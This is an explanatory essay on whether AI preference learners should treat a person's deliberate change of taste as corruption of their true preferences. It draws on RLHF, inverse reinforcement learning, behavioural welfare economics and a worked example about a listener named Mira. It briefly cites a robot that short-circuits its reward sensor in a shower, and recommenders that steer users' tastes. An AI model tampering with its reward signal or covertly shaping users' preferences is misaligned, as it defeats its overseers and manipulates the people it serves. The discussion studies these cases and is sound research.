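# Should a Preference Learner Treat Self-Directed Preference Change as Corruption of True Preferences?

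## What a preference learner does, and what would count as corruption

A preference learner is an AI system that uses a person's choices, ratings or statements to infer what they want, and then acts on the result. Music and film recommenders and some of the training methods behind chat assistants work this way. Most of these systems make the simplifying assumption that a person's choices come from one set of preferences, which stays the same from when the system gathers its data to when it acts.

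People sometimes make self-directed preference changes, which are changes in what they want that they intended and worked to bring about. Someone may take up running in the hope of coming to enjoy it, or cut down on salt until salty food loses its appeal. When such a project succeeds, the person's later choices contradict the earlier ones, and a preference learner has to interpret the contradiction. The later choices might be errors, better evidence of a preference the person had all along, or expressions of a new preference that the system has reason to respect in its own right. Choosing between these interpretations requires some idea of how a learner infers preferences from choices.

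### From choices to a reward function

A learner represents a person's wants as a reward function, written r, which assigns a number to each outcome. The more the person wants the outcome, the higher the number. Nobody can observe r directly. The learner observes choices, so its designers must supply a rule that connects choices to rewards, and the most common one in this field is the Boltzmann choice rule. Under this rule the probability that a person picks an option is proportional to the exponential of β times its reward. For two options, a and b:

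P(a over b) = exp(β · r(a)) / (exp(β · r(a)) + exp(β · r(b)))

Only the difference between the two rewards matters, since adding the same amount to both leaves the probability unchanged. The parameter β (beta) expresses how closely choices follow rewards. If a is worth 1 more than b, the person picks a about 73% of the time when β is 1 and about 95% of the time when β is 3. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) note in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that choices are completely random when β is zero, and that the person always picks the best option when β is infinite. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, offer a justification for the rule, which follows if we assume that people settle, on average, for something within a certain margin of the best available option, and assume as little else as possible. A wider margin means a lower β.

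The learner applies the rule in reverse, inferring the reward function from the choices. It starts with a probability for each candidate reward function. After each choice, it multiplies each candidate's probability by the probability that candidate gave to the choice, then rescales the results to sum to one. The candidates that best predicted the choice become more probable. Practical systems usually approximate this calculation, or look only for the one reward function that makes the recorded choices most likely.

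Inverse reinforcement learning applies the method to observed behaviour. It searches for a reward function that would explain the behaviour, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning searches for behaviour that earns a high reward under a given reward function. Jeon and colleagues illustrate this with a small grid on which a person demonstrates a route around a rug to a goal. The demonstration counts against reward functions on which crossing the rug is good or reaching the goal is bad, because the person could have crossed the rug or taken a route that didn't reach the goal. The inference therefore depends on the options the person passed over, most of which the learner never sees and has to assume.

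Commercial recommenders do something similar but looser. *Recognising the importance of preference change* (Franklin, Ashton and colleagues, 2022) describes how they infer users' tastes from what those users have listened to or clicked on. It adds that many platforms have moved away from user ratings because ratings predict behaviour less well. Such a service learns a good deal about what its users play but very little about which tastes they would like to have.

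Learning from human feedback means asking people what they prefer instead of watching what they do. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) showed people pairs of one- to two-second video clips of a simulated robot or an Atari game and asked which clip was better. A neural network learned to predict the answers by scoring each moment of a clip, adding up the scores and applying the exponential formula to the totals. A second network then learned to control the robot or play the game, using the predicted scores as its reward. Fifteen minutes to five hours of human feedback was enough for most tasks.

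The same recipe later went into language models under the name reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which is now one stage among several in turning a raw language model into an assistant. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, sets out the standard version. A person compares two responses to a prompt, and the reward model assigns each response a score. For each comparison, training reduces the quantity

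−log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

where σ is the function that turns a difference in scores into a probability. The loss is large when the model scores the rejected response higher, and close to zero when it puts the chosen one far ahead. This is the Boltzmann rule for two options with β set to 1, which statisticians know as the Bradley–Terry model. Demonstrations and comparisons thus share one piece of mathematics. Jeon and colleagues treat both as choices from a set, with two members in a comparison and every possible course of action in a demonstration.

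Preference learners differ in whose preferences they learn. As Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out, the annotators who compare a chatbot's responses mostly judge whether a response is helpful or harmless, and do not report what they want for themselves. Changing preferences are the most serious problem for a learner that follows one person over months or years and serves that same person.

### Where the fixed preference comes in

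The reward function in these formulas does not depend on time. *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (2025) states that comparisons yield a reward function if one assumes that people's preferences come from that function. The standard method then multiplies the probabilities of all the comparisons in the data, so a choice from January is treated the same as one from June, and reordering the data would not change the result.

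The learner treats anything that a single r cannot explain as noise. A low β accounts for some of it. Christiano and colleagues also assumed a 10% chance that the person answers at random, reasoning that human raters make mistakes at a constant rate even when one clip is obviously better. That is sensible for contractors who spend a few seconds on each pair, but a learner with only a fixed reward and random error cannot represent a change of mind.

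Letting the person learn does not remove the assumption of a fixed reward function. Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, criticise earlier work on inverse reinforcement learning for assuming that a person's way of choosing stays constant over time. Their example is a film viewer who tries a range of genres before deciding that thrillers are best. In one version of their model, the viewer acts on a reward estimate that improves with experience and converges to a fixed "ground-truth" reward function.

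Researchers in the field know that people don't fit the assumption of fixed preferences. Lambert observes that reinforcement learning expects stable rewards, whereas human preferences drift constantly, and *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) reviews decades of psychology and economics that support the same point. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) instead proposes inferring a reward function afresh from a handful of current examples, with the person's response times as extra evidence. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) models change directly with the Dynamic Reward MDP, in which the reward function can shift and the AI can influence it. The assumption is still defensible for short interactions, because someone who spends an afternoon comparing pairs of summaries is unlikely to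 acquire new values between the first pair and the last. That defence doesn't apply to a personal assistant that stays with its user for ten years.

### What corruption means

*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) gives the most careful definition of corruption in this area. In its model, each state of the world has a true reward, and a corruption function turns that into the observed reward the learning system receives. The reward is corrupted wherever the two differ. In one example, a household robot finds that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor, so the observed reward jumps to the maximum while the true reward stays low.

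Corruption differs from ordinary noise because it can bias readings in one direction. Noisy readings scatter around the true value, so their errors average out with enough data. When readings are biased, more data only makes the system more confident of the wrong answer. Faulty sensors are one cause. Everitt and colleagues also list a human supervisor who has been deceived or improperly influenced, and a system that misinterprets the supervisor's actions.

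For a preference learner, corruption is a gap between the signal it receives and the preference its designers want it to track. This definition needs a target that exists independently of the signal, and calling a change in the signal corruption also requires assuming that the target stayed the same. If a thermometer reads 20 degrees in the morning and 25 at noon, the rise shows a fault only if the room has not warmed up. In Everitt and colleagues' model, the true reward is typically fixed, though unknown to the system. That assumption is harmless in the case of the shower and the short circuit. Applied to a person who has deliberately changed what they want, it presupposes the answer to the question under dispute, because there would be no gap if the person's preference had changed along with their choices.

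A learner generally cannot tell from the signal alone whether the target moved, as one of the paper's theorems shows. For any true reward function with values between 0 and 1, and any corruption function, we can reverse the true rewards, so that 0.9 becomes 0.1, and alter the corruption function so that it undoes the reversal before applying the original corruption. The observed rewards stay the same. Without some restriction on what corruption can look like, no policy can guarantee a worst-case shortfall in true reward below half of the worst possible. The robot that leaves the shower to bake cakes cannot rule out that the cake reward is the corrupt one. Judging a reward corrupt therefore requires an assumption from outside the data about where distortion is likely.

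### Mira and the five readings

In an invented example, Mira listens to music through an assistant that learns from what she plays. For ten weeks she picks pop over jazz 80% of the time. She then decides that she wants to love jazz. She practises by replaying the same recordings until she can follow them, and ends up picking jazz 80% of the time. Her wish to love jazz is a higher-order preference, a preference about which preferences to have. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues mention a very similar case, practising an art form to appreciate it better, as a way people voluntarily change their values.

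The assistant could read the change in Mira's choices as noise around a preference that never moved. A single reward function fitted to equal stretches of both periods would rate the genres equally. To see how much people waver, consider *Moral Change or Noise?*, in which Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) asked people to decide which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney, and repeated some of the pairs over several sessions. Among the 404 who completed at least three sessions, answers to a repeated pair changed about 6–20% of the time on average, and more often when the case was hard. The comparison is rough because allocating kidneys is very different from choosing what to listen to. But Mira's shift is much larger, goes in one direction and lasts, which would be unexpected if her choices were only varying around a constant preference.

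A lapse is a choice that goes against a preference the person still holds. The typical cause is temptation, and Kanwal and Tran cite extensive evidence that people give too much weight to immediate gratification even when it conflicts with their longer-term goals. This describes Mira when she is tired and puts on pop halfway through her project. Temptation explains the final weeks less easily, since jazz was never the tempting option. But choosing jazz could itself be a lapse if Mira still enjoys pop more and picks jazz out of pride or stubbornness.

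The change could also be a discovery. Perhaps Mira would always have loved jazz but had never heard enough of it to know. She would then be like the film viewer who gradually discovers a taste for thrillers, and the assistant should treat her first ten weeks of choices as made when she knew little about her own taste. Her underlying reward function stays fixed, and only her estimate of it and the assistant's improve.

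The word "corruption" most naturally describes preference change caused by outside influence. Suppose the service had been pushing jazz because the recordings cost less to license. Franklin and colleagues warn that recommenders can shift tastes through a feedback loop, where suggestions alter behaviour, which in turn alters preferences. They draw on an account of autonomy under which changes that work below a person's awareness are unacceptable, but self-induced ones, such as learning and "character planning", are acceptable. Mira's project looks like character planning, but her decision to love jazz may itself have come from a friend or an advertisement, so the distinction is not clean.

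The remaining possibility is real change. Mira preferred pop, she now prefers jazz, and neither set of choices was a mistake. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues distinguish this from discovery because the later preference is no better informed or more rational than the earlier one. It is the one reading that a single undated reward function cannot express. The distinction hardly matters for tonight's playlist, since both readings favour jazz, but it changes how the learner should interpret the past ten weeks. If Mira discovered a preference for jazz, her pop choices reflected a misunderstanding of what she wanted. If her preference changed, they are an accurate record of what she wanted then.

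There are two competing positions on cases like Mira's. According to the corruption view, her project changed the preferences she expresses but not her true ones, so her later choices are distorted evidence of what she prefers. On this view, the learner should correct for the distortion or discount those choices, and keep serving the preference it found before the project.

According to the respect view, preferences that a person has deliberately developed have authority that does not depend on their earlier preferences. On this view, the learner should replace Mira's preference for pop with her love of jazz in its model of what she wants.

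## What "true preferences" could mean

The corruption view is correct only if Mira has a true preference that stayed the same while her choices changed. Philosophers and economists have proposed several accounts of what a true preference might be. Most of these accounts were meant for other problems, such as people who choose differently when someone rearranges the menu, act on false beliefs, or give in to temptation. The accounts lead to different conclusions about Mira, and some lead to none without a further assumption about whether deliberate change counts.

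### Preferences with the mistakes removed

Economists usually judge a policy by how well it satisfies people's preferences, and they assume that those preferences are stable and unaffected by irrelevant features of the situation. Experiments have undermined this assumption. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, recount one in which students valued a coffee mug. Students who chose between the mug and various sums of money valued it at a median of $3.12. Students who first received the mug and then said what they would sell it for valued it at a median of $7.12. Both groups could go home with the same things, and it isn't obvious which figure is mistaken.

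A common response is preference purification, in which the analyst treats inconsistent choices as mistakes, works out what the person would have chosen without those mistakes, and takes the reconstructed preferences as the true ones. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein, who popularised the policy of "nudging" people towards better choices, describe a decision without mistakes as one made with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive ability and complete self-control.

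True preferences can sometimes be reconstructed by calculation. Infante and colleagues discuss a method by Bleichrodt, Pinto-Prades and Wakker for a doctor who must choose a treatment for an unconscious patient. The patient once answered a survey about hypothetical treatments, but the answers conflict. The doctor fits a model that allows for two biases, weighting losses too heavily and distorting probabilities. The doctor then resets both to the values a perfectly rational chooser would have and uses the corrected model to pick the treatment. A preference learner could do the same by adding terms for known biases to its choice rule and removing them before it acts.

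This method has little to correct in Mira's case. When she picked pop in week three, she was paying attention, knew what she was choosing and was not giving in to temptation. The same is true when she picks jazz after the project. Removing mistakes therefore leaves pop as her true preference in week three and jazz as her true preference now. If the analyst also insists that true preferences are stable, at least one period must contain a mistake, but the definition does not determine which, so it leaves open whether her taste for jazz is a true preference.

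A longer list of mistakes would not help much. The philosopher Daniel Hausman, whose work Infante and colleagues examine, lists both conformity and inertia as flaws that can distort a preference. If Mira took up jazz to fit in with her friends, conformity would count against jazz, but inertia could equally count against her ten weeks of pop.

### The inner rational agent

Infante and colleagues argue that purification treats each person as a perfectly rational agent inside a psychological shell, which distorts the agent's consistent preferences before they affect behaviour. Nobody in the debate believes this literally. They object that the method works only if people have some capacity for error-free reasoning that would produce consistent preferences, and that psychology offers no evidence of one.

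They support this with a thought experiment about an ordinary man called Joe, who picks cake or fruit depending on which the cafeteria displays more prominently. SuperReasoner is exactly like Joe except that he has unlimited information, attention, intelligence and self-control. He knows what the cake would do to his health and how much he would enjoy it, but these facts do not settle how much health should count against enjoyment. If sound reasoning leaves that open, SuperReasoner can follow his inclination towards the more prominent item without making an error. Taking away Joe's errors would then reveal no hidden preference between cake and fruit. Even if we insisted that a rational person must rank every pair of options, SuperReasoner would have to invent a ranking that Joe never had.

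The critique allows for clear mistakes. Some people buy energy from the more expensive of two suppliers because the tariffs are confusing, and Infante and colleagues accept that these people really prefer to pay less. Their choice doesn't match the objective ranking of the suppliers by price. Musical taste is more like the choice between cake and fruit, because there is no objective ranking of genres to check Mira's choices against.

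In *On the Econ within*, Hausman (2016) questions the charge that purified preferences have no psychological basis. As a counterexample, he describes a Joe who cares about his health and appearance and deeply regrets his sugar binges. Hausman argues that we can infer that this Joe prefers fruit without supposing that anyone is reasoning perfectly inside him. In their reply, *'On the Econ within'* (2016), Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden point out that Joe's regrets also depend on where he is. He regrets the cake when he is in front of the mirror, but in the cafeteria he would have regretted not bringing enough money to buy it. The regret alone does not give us a reason to favour the judgement he makes at the mirror.

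Thoma (2020), in *On the Possibility of an Anti-Paternalist Behavioural Welfare Economics*, finds the idea of a hidden preference ambiguous. If such a preference is a mental state the person already has, then everyone who chooses inconsistently is acting against their own better judgement, which is implausible. If it is only what they would prefer in better circumstances, it may have little to do with what they care about now. Thoma proposes starting from the person's current ends and correcting only their reasoning about how to achieve them. Sugden, in *A response to six comments on The Community of Advantage*, replies that context-dependence "goes all the way down", because momentary cues can affect people's sense of what matters just as they affect their choice of snack.

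*Permissible preference purification* (2023) separates two claims in this critique. The first is that economists have not justified assuming that true preferences are independent of context. The second, stronger claim is that they cannot justify it, because some true preferences depend on context.

Neither claim shows that Mira has no true preference. Joe's ranking flips with the layout of a counter, whereas hers is steady for weeks at a time. But after the critique, the burden of proof is on anyone who says that a constant preference lies beneath the change. Thoma's version would not provide a constant preference, since it starts from a person's current ends. If Mira now values jazz for its own sake, her new taste would be a true preference under that version.

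### Unambiguous choice

Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, avoid hidden preferences by defining what is better for a person directly in terms of choices. They describe a choice situation by the set of available options, X, and an ancillary condition, d. An ancillary condition is a circumstance that may affect the choice but that the analyst does not count as part of the options, such as the order in which they appear or the time of choosing. C(X, d) is the set of options the person is willing to choose in that situation. Option x is unambiguously chosen over option y, written x P* y, when

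y is not in C(X, d) for any situation (X, d) in which both x and y are available.

Bernheim and Rangel's criterion, P*, ranks x above y if the person never chooses y when they could have x. Where choices conflict, it leaves the options unranked. Bernheim and Rangel prove that P* has no cycles, such as x above y, y above z and z above x. They also prove that any other criterion that never overrules a person's choices ranks fewer pairs of options.

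To apply this to Mira, let d₁ be the first ten weeks and d₂ the period after her project, and treat her usual pick in each period as her choice:

C({pop, jazz}, d₁) = {pop}

C({pop, jazz}, d₂) = {jazz}

Neither pop nor jazz is unambiguously chosen over the other, because Mira chooses pop in d₁ and jazz in d₂. Pooling the two periods therefore leaves the genres unranked and her new taste undetermined. The criterion can still rank both genres above opera if she has never picked opera when either was available. An assistant could then rule out opera but would not know whether to play pop or jazz.

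Treating Mira's usual pick as her choice ignores the 20% of the time when she picks the less favoured genre. A single jazz track in week three is enough to stop pop from ranking above jazz, even within the first period. A learner that expects people's choices to vary at random would need a version of the rule that is less strict than "never".

Bernheim and Rangel allow the analyst to leave out choices that people make when they misunderstand their options, for example because of a failure of attention, memory or forecasting. They mention American visitors to Britain who step into the road after looking only left, although they know that traffic comes from the right. If Mira avoided jazz because she wrongly expected not to enjoy it, the analyst leaves out her early choices and jazz ranks above pop. That would be a case of discovery. If she was right that she wouldn't have enjoyed jazz at the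 time, the analyst keeps her early choices and the genres remain unranked.

Sugden objects that leaving out choices in this way is still purification. He discusses an experiment in which people valued the same investment under two descriptions, one giving the final payout and the other the rate of return. When participants misunderstood compound interest, the researchers, who included Bernheim, took the valuation based on the payout as the correct one. Sugden replies that both descriptions are accurate, and that people without financial training do not value an investment by calculating a payout and then discounting it. According to Sugden, Bernheim answers that the method corrects only errors of fact or logic, not people's judgements about what matters to them. *In defense of behavioral welfare economics* (Bernheim, 2021) continues the defence. On Bernheim's terms, an analyst would need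 evidence of a factual or logical error before discarding either of Mira's periods.

The result for Mira also depends on what we count as an option. Bernheim and Rangel treat hunger as part of the option, because it changes the experience of eating no matter who chooses the meal. Mira's trained ear similarly changes her experience of jazz, so we could distinguish jazz she can follow from jazz she can't. Her choices would then be consistent, since she prefers pop to jazz she can't follow and prefers jazz she can follow to pop. Pooling the two periods under the plain labels "pop" and "jazz" therefore assumes that her training makes no difference to her experience of the music. Bernheim and Rangel accept that analysts will draw this line in different places, and they consider it a merit of their framework that it shows exactly where those analysts disagree.

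### What a better-informed person would want

Another approach defines true preferences as informed preferences, the ones a person would have if they knew more. This fits the film viewer who discovers a taste for thrillers, and also people with false beliefs, such as someone who orders a dish without knowing that it contains an ingredient they hate. An assistant that served informed preferences would go by what that person would have ordered had they known, rather than the dish they did order.

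Whether Mira's love of jazz counts as an informed preference depends on what information includes. If it means facts she could read or hear about, then in week three she could have known the history of jazz, what critics admire in it and even that practice would make her love it, and still have enjoyed pop more. Pop would then be her informed preference before the project and jazz her informed preference after it. If information also includes knowing what jazz sounds like to a trained listener, Mira could acquire it only by training, so the "informed" Mira has already changed. Jazz is then her true preference only because the definition includes the change. By the same method, pop would be her true preference if we imagined a Mira who had spent those months studying pop production instead.

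Informed preferences can also differ greatly from those of the person they are meant to serve. Thoma imagines someone who has absorbed all publicly available information and so no longer wants to read. This doesn't show whether the actual, ignorant person has an interest in reading. Grill, in *Respect for what?*, adds that a person could learn unlimited facts and draw unlimited inferences, any of which might change their preferences. The resulting preferences could be those of a very different person. Full information also doesn't guarantee that a person's preferences will be consistent.

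In ideal-adviser theories, a person's true preferences are what a fully informed and rational version of that person would want their actual self to want. The philosopher Peter Railton developed a well-known theory of this kind in the 1980s. These theories deal with Thoma's example because an adviser who has no more use for books can still recommend them to someone who has read very few. Mira's adviser might recommend learning to love jazz if the pleasure would be worth the effort. But the adviser also needs a standard for comparing a life of enjoying pop with a life of enjoying jazz. Unless the theory supplies one, it doesn't determine whether Mira's new taste is a true preference.

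Eliezer Yudkowsky's proposal of coherent extrapolated volition, published in 2004 as a goal for a very powerful AI, goes further. The AI would work out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wished to be, and would act where those extrapolated wishes agreed. The proposal concerns humanity as a whole, but its starting point can be applied to one person. Knowing more and thinking faster would probably not give Mira a love of jazz, because she acquired it by listening, not reasoning. Being more like the person she wished to be would favour jazz, provided that her wish survived the extra thought. She might instead conclude that she only wanted to impress a friend, and her new taste would then count as false. Nobody can carry out the extrapolation, so in practice we can't tell which verdict it would give.

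Zhi-Xuan and colleagues see some promise in this family of ideas. They suggest that an AI system could model people as reasoners with limited time and memory, and infer what they would come to want if they thought harder about their values. But they call informed preferences a partial solution, because these preferences can also change. They can change through drift, when tastes shift gradually without any particular decision; through volition, as in Mira's project; or through transformation, when an experience such as taking up a new way of life reshapes what a person values. Mira could have been fully informed both before and after her project, so both her preferences would pass the test, and it would give no basis for choosing between them. Preferences that adapt to oppressive or addictive surroundings pose a further problem, because we may trust the later preference less.

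A defender of informed preferences could answer that Mira's project was partly a form of learning. Practice taught her to hear things in the recordings that she had missed, so her later choices draw on more knowledge. That is plausible for jazz but much less so for the person who cuts down on salt and has learned little about it. The argument from Zhi-Xuan and colleagues is therefore strongest for changes that come from habit and weaker for those that come from study. They propose aligning assistants with norms for the role of a good assistant, rather than with a person's preferences alone.

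### Endorsement and the true self

Pettigrew (2021), in *Autonomy for Changing Selves*, reviews an approach that settles conflicts between preferences using higher-order preferences. When a person's preferences at two times conflict, we ask which one the person would prefer to have. Mira wanted to love jazz before she did. As long as she still approves of the taste, it counts as a true preference, and her project brought her choices into line with a preference she already endorsed. Of all the accounts, this one supports the respect view most directly.

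The account works less well when approval changes along with the taste. Pettigrew considers someone deciding whether to adopt a child. This person now values time with friends and volunteering more than raising a child, and is glad to have those priorities. After adopting, they would value raising the child more and be glad of that. Their higher-order preferences before and after adopting conflict, just as their ordinary ones do. Mira avoids this problem only because her wish came before the taste and outlasted the project. If she had drifted into liking jazz and approved of it afterwards, the account would give a different answer for each period.

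Pettigrew also asks why the higher-order preference should take priority, since Mira could have restored harmony by giving up her wish to love jazz. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt's theory of free will also relies on higher-order preferences, and it faces a similar question about where their authority comes from. Bernheim and Rangel reach a related conclusion about asking people which of their own choices should count. Suppose someone prefers fruit when choosing a day ahead and cake when the moment arrives. We might ask them which decision should count, but they would have to answer in advance, as they did when they chose fruit. Their answer is one more choice made from a particular point of view, and a still higher-level choice could contradict it. Likewise, Mira decided she wanted to love jazz before she knew what loving it was like.

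True-self accounts hold that some preferences come from who a person really is and others from a source with less authority. Pettigrew's example is a person at work who wants to spend five minutes on social media but would rather not log on at all than spend half an hour there. Once logged on, they want to stay for half an hour, and after logging off they return to their original view. According to the true-self account, their true preference never changed, and the urge to stay had no authority. The account describes Mira well when she is tired and puts on pop halfway through the project.

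The completed change is harder to describe this way. As Pettigrew notes, we readily side with the earlier preference in cases of temptation, where the change is brief and tied to a particular situation, but not when the change is lasting and follows a profound event such as becoming a parent. Whether Mira's love of jazz is a true preference depends on what her true self consists of. It is false, as the corruption view requires, if her true self consists of the tastes she has without working at them, but true if it consists of the commitments she has deliberately taken on. The first account needs further defence, because Mira's taste for pop also had causes, such as what her friends and the radio happened to play.

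Asking Mira which self is the true one is unlikely to help, because her answer may depend on when we ask. Infante and colleagues make this point about Joe, whose idea of his true self may change between standing in the cafeteria and looking in the mirror. Mira might have called herself a pop fan at heart in week three and a jazz lover after the project. We could also look for a constant preference beneath both tastes, such as a desire for enjoyable music, as the economists George Stigler and Gary Becker did in their theory of stable tastes. Each genre would then have matched her true preference when she chose it.

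### Respect for choices and preferences together

Each of these accounts gives one thing authority over the rest. Grill argues that respecting a person means giving weight to their choices and actual preferences, with extra weight given to true preferences. A choice is what the person does, and an actual preference is a comparison they really make, taking into account everything they care about.

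A person's choices can differ from their preferences. In an example from John Stuart Mill, a man steps onto a bridge without knowing it is unsafe. He chooses to cross, but he has a much stronger preference not to fall into the river. Choices also matter when a person has no preference between the options. If someone picks one of two hummus wraps they like equally and a colleague swaps it for the other, the colleague has been disrespectful.

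Grill defines true preferences as a subset of a person's actual preferences that could all be satisfied together in the real world. When preferences conflict, we drop as few as possible and favour the more intense ones, measuring intensity by what the person would sacrifice to satisfy them. In a variation on the bridge case, the man believes that crossing will save his family, but nothing he does can save them. His preference for saving them is therefore not a true preference, and stopping him better serves his remaining preferences. Because the method only removes preferences, it needs neither an inner rational agent nor an imaginary, perfectly informed person.

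Halfway through the project, Mira might want to relax with pop tonight with an intensity of 2 and to practise jazz with an intensity of 3. She cannot do both, so her true preference is to practise. If she puts on pop anyway, her choice still deserves some respect. After the project, she actually has the preference for jazz and can satisfy it, so it is a true preference unless it conflicts with something she wants more. Her old preference for pop can't be a true preference if she no longer holds it, although Grill remarks that respect takes account of past as well as present preferences.

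The method does not depend on where a preference came from. If the music service had steered Mira towards jazz to save on licence fees, her new taste could pass the same test. Grill deliberately sets manipulation aside to deal with ordinary cases, so an assistant would need another way to detect it. The assistant would also need to decide how to weigh a choice, an actual preference and a true preference when they conflict, and Grill doubts that any principle can settle that.

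## Why choices alone do not show whether a preference changed

Under many accounts of true preferences, we can judge Mira's case only once we know whether she made a discovery, is acting against what she wants, or has really changed. Her music assistant starts with only a dated list of the tracks she played and must infer from it which explanation is right.

### What a learner with one reward function infers

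Suppose Mira makes the same number of choices every week, and set aside the weeks she spent practising. With β set to 1, the Boltzmann rule gives a simple way back from choices to rewards. If a person picks jazz over pop with probability p, jazz is worth more to them than pop by

ln(p / (1 − p))

In the first ten weeks Mira picked jazz 20% of the time, so jazz was worth about 1.4 less to her than pop. Since the project she has picked it 80% of the time, so it is now worth about 1.4 more. A learner with a single reward function must fit one difference in value to both periods. After ten weeks of the new pattern, jazz makes up half of her recorded choices, and the best-fitting difference is zero. The learner infers that Mira is indifferent between the genres, although she was not indifferent in any of those weeks.

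More data corrects the estimate slowly. After n weeks of the new pattern, the share of jazz in the whole record is

(10 × 0.2 + n × 0.8) / (10 + n)

This comes to 60% after 20 weeks and only 70% after 50. Reaching 79% takes 590 weeks, more than eleven years. The delay does little harm to tonight's playlist, because the learner already rates jazz slightly higher after week ten, but it does more harm when the assistant has to estimate how strong the preference is, such as when judging whether a jazz concert is worth the ticket price. At 70%, the learner estimates jazz's lead at about 0.85, when it is really about 1.4.

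A better learner could notice that a single number doesn't fit Mira's choices. Suppose she makes one choice a week, picking pop in eight of the ten weeks before the project and jazz in eight of the ten weeks after it. A model in which her 80% preference for pop becomes an 80% preference for jazz makes this record about 47 times as probable as a model in which she picks at random throughout. Choices can therefore show quite quickly that Mira's behaviour changed, but it is harder to tell why.

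### Three explanations with the same predictions

Discovery, lapse and real change can explain Mira's record equally well. Her choices depend on how far jazz is ahead of pop when she chooses. To match the record, that lead must be about −1.4 before the project and +1.4 after it. The table shows one way each explanation can produce those numbers.

| Explanation | True lead of jazz before | True lead of jazz after | What else affects her choices |
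|---|---|---|---|
| Discovery | +1.4 | +1.4 | Before the project, she underestimates jazz by 2.8 |
| Lapse | −1.4 | −1.4 | After the project, pride adds 2.8 to jazz |
| Real change | −1.4 | +1.4 | Nothing |

All three explanations predict a 20% chance of choosing jazz before the project and an 80% chance after it. Because they assign each choice the same probability, observing choices can't change how likely the learner thinks each explanation is. If the learner started with 50% on discovery, 30% on real change and 20% on lapse, it would still have those probabilities after observing ten years of listening.

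Li, Paranjape and colleagues (2026) built *HorizonBench* to test whether language models keep up with a user's changing preferences. Real conversations cannot supply the correct answers, because the same history can fit several different sequences of preferences. They therefore first decided what a simulated user wanted and which life events changed it, then generated six months of conversation to match, whereas Mira's assistant has only the history.

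Someone could object that the table makes the three explanations match by design, while real cases leave more clues. Pride might give way when Mira is tired, and a discovery might come suddenly, with the first record that suits her. A year of steady jazz counts against the more ordinary kinds of pride. But such evidence counts against particular versions of an explanation, and another version often still fits. Discovery can be gradual, for example, if Mira needs many hearings to find out what she thinks of jazz.

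The learner's starting odds therefore matter a great deal, and data about other people could inform them. Li and colleagues followed 160 people for 13 weeks. At each survey, participants described a new experience they had planned and rated six preferences that it might affect, then rated the same six again about two weeks later. For 17.5% of the 470 experiences that took place and had complete ratings, two to five of the six preferences shifted by at least three points on a seven-point scale. This suggests that large shifts around a new experience are fairly common. We can't tell how many were real changes, because participants might have guessed wrongly beforehand about what they would like.

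The explanations imply different things about situations that never arose. If Mira discovered that she liked jazz, an accurate idea of how much she would enjoy it would have led her to choose it in week three. If her preference really changed, she would still have chosen pop in week three, because she enjoyed it more at the time. If she is acting out of pride, she would go back to pop once nobody could see her listening history. The assistant can still test for pride by offering her a private mode, but it cannot go back to week three to test the other two explanations.

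Mira's own statements could also help, whether she volunteers them or the assistant asks for them. "I was wrong about jazz" suggests discovery, while "I liked pop then and I like jazz now" suggests real change. "I feel I ought to be playing this" would suggest a lapse.

### Why complete evidence would still not be enough

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that no amount of evidence about behaviour can settle the question on its own. They imagine an observer who knows a person's whole policy, meaning what the person would do in every possible situation. For Mira, that would include what she plays in private and how she would answer any question about her taste.

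The observer tries to split the policy into a reward function, R, and a planner, p, which turns wants into behaviour and contains all the person's biases and mistakes. A pair fits if applying the planner to the reward function produces the policy. The theorem is that for any policy and any reward function, some planner makes the pair fit. The proof takes one line, since we can always choose a planner that ignores the reward function and produces the observed policy. We could therefore claim that Mira has only ever wanted opera, and that her planner makes her play pop and then jazz.

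The obvious reply is that we should prefer simple explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that generates it, and they show that three absurd explanations are among the simplest:

- The person wants nothing and just happens to behave this way.
- The person wants to do exactly what they do, and does it perfectly.
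- The person wants the opposite of everything they do, and always makes the worst choice.

None of the absurd explanations can be much longer than the simplest explanation that fits. Any planner and reward function that fit the behaviour already contain the policy, because applying the planner to the reward function produces it. Turning that policy into one of the absurd explanations takes only a few more lines of code. We can also reverse the signs in a sensible explanation, turning Mira's likes into dislikes and having her planner pursue what she dislikes. This gives the same behaviour from a program of about the same length.

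These results assume a reasonable programming language, since someone could design a language in which the sensible explanation is very short. Armstrong and Mindermann also argue for the conjecture that sensible explanations are more complex than the absurd ones, but the sign reversal does not depend on it.

They conclude that the observer needs normative assumptions, meaning assumptions about what people tend to want or what counts as reasonable behaviour. No amount of observation could supply these. People understand one another because they share many of them. For example, we treat Mira's private listening as a test of pride because we assume that people follow their own taste more closely when nobody is watching. The Boltzmann rule is another normative assumption.

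In one of their examples, Alice is playing poker against Bob. She holds a full house, which very few hands could beat, but Bob has been betting confidently. Alice calls his bet. She may want to win money and trust the odds, or she may want to flatter Bob by losing and believe his confidence means he has the better hand. These two possible reward functions are opposites, yet both lead her to call. We could tell them apart by examining her reasoning to see whether she estimates her chances from the cards or from Bob's manner. We could also watch what she does when she knows Bob's hand, but interpreting that would again require assumptions about people like Alice.

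In an appendix to the paper, Armstrong and Mindermann come close to formalising the dispute over Mira. They add a switch to their model that, when on, makes the person follow a different policy from their usual one. They intend it to represent manipulation, from misleading advertisements to drugs and brain surgery. One explanation that fits the behaviour is that the person is always rational but has different rewards when the switch is on. Another is that the rewards stay the same but the person then stops acting on them. If the switch stands for Mira's project, the first explanation corresponds to the respect view and the second to the corruption view, and both fit everything she does.

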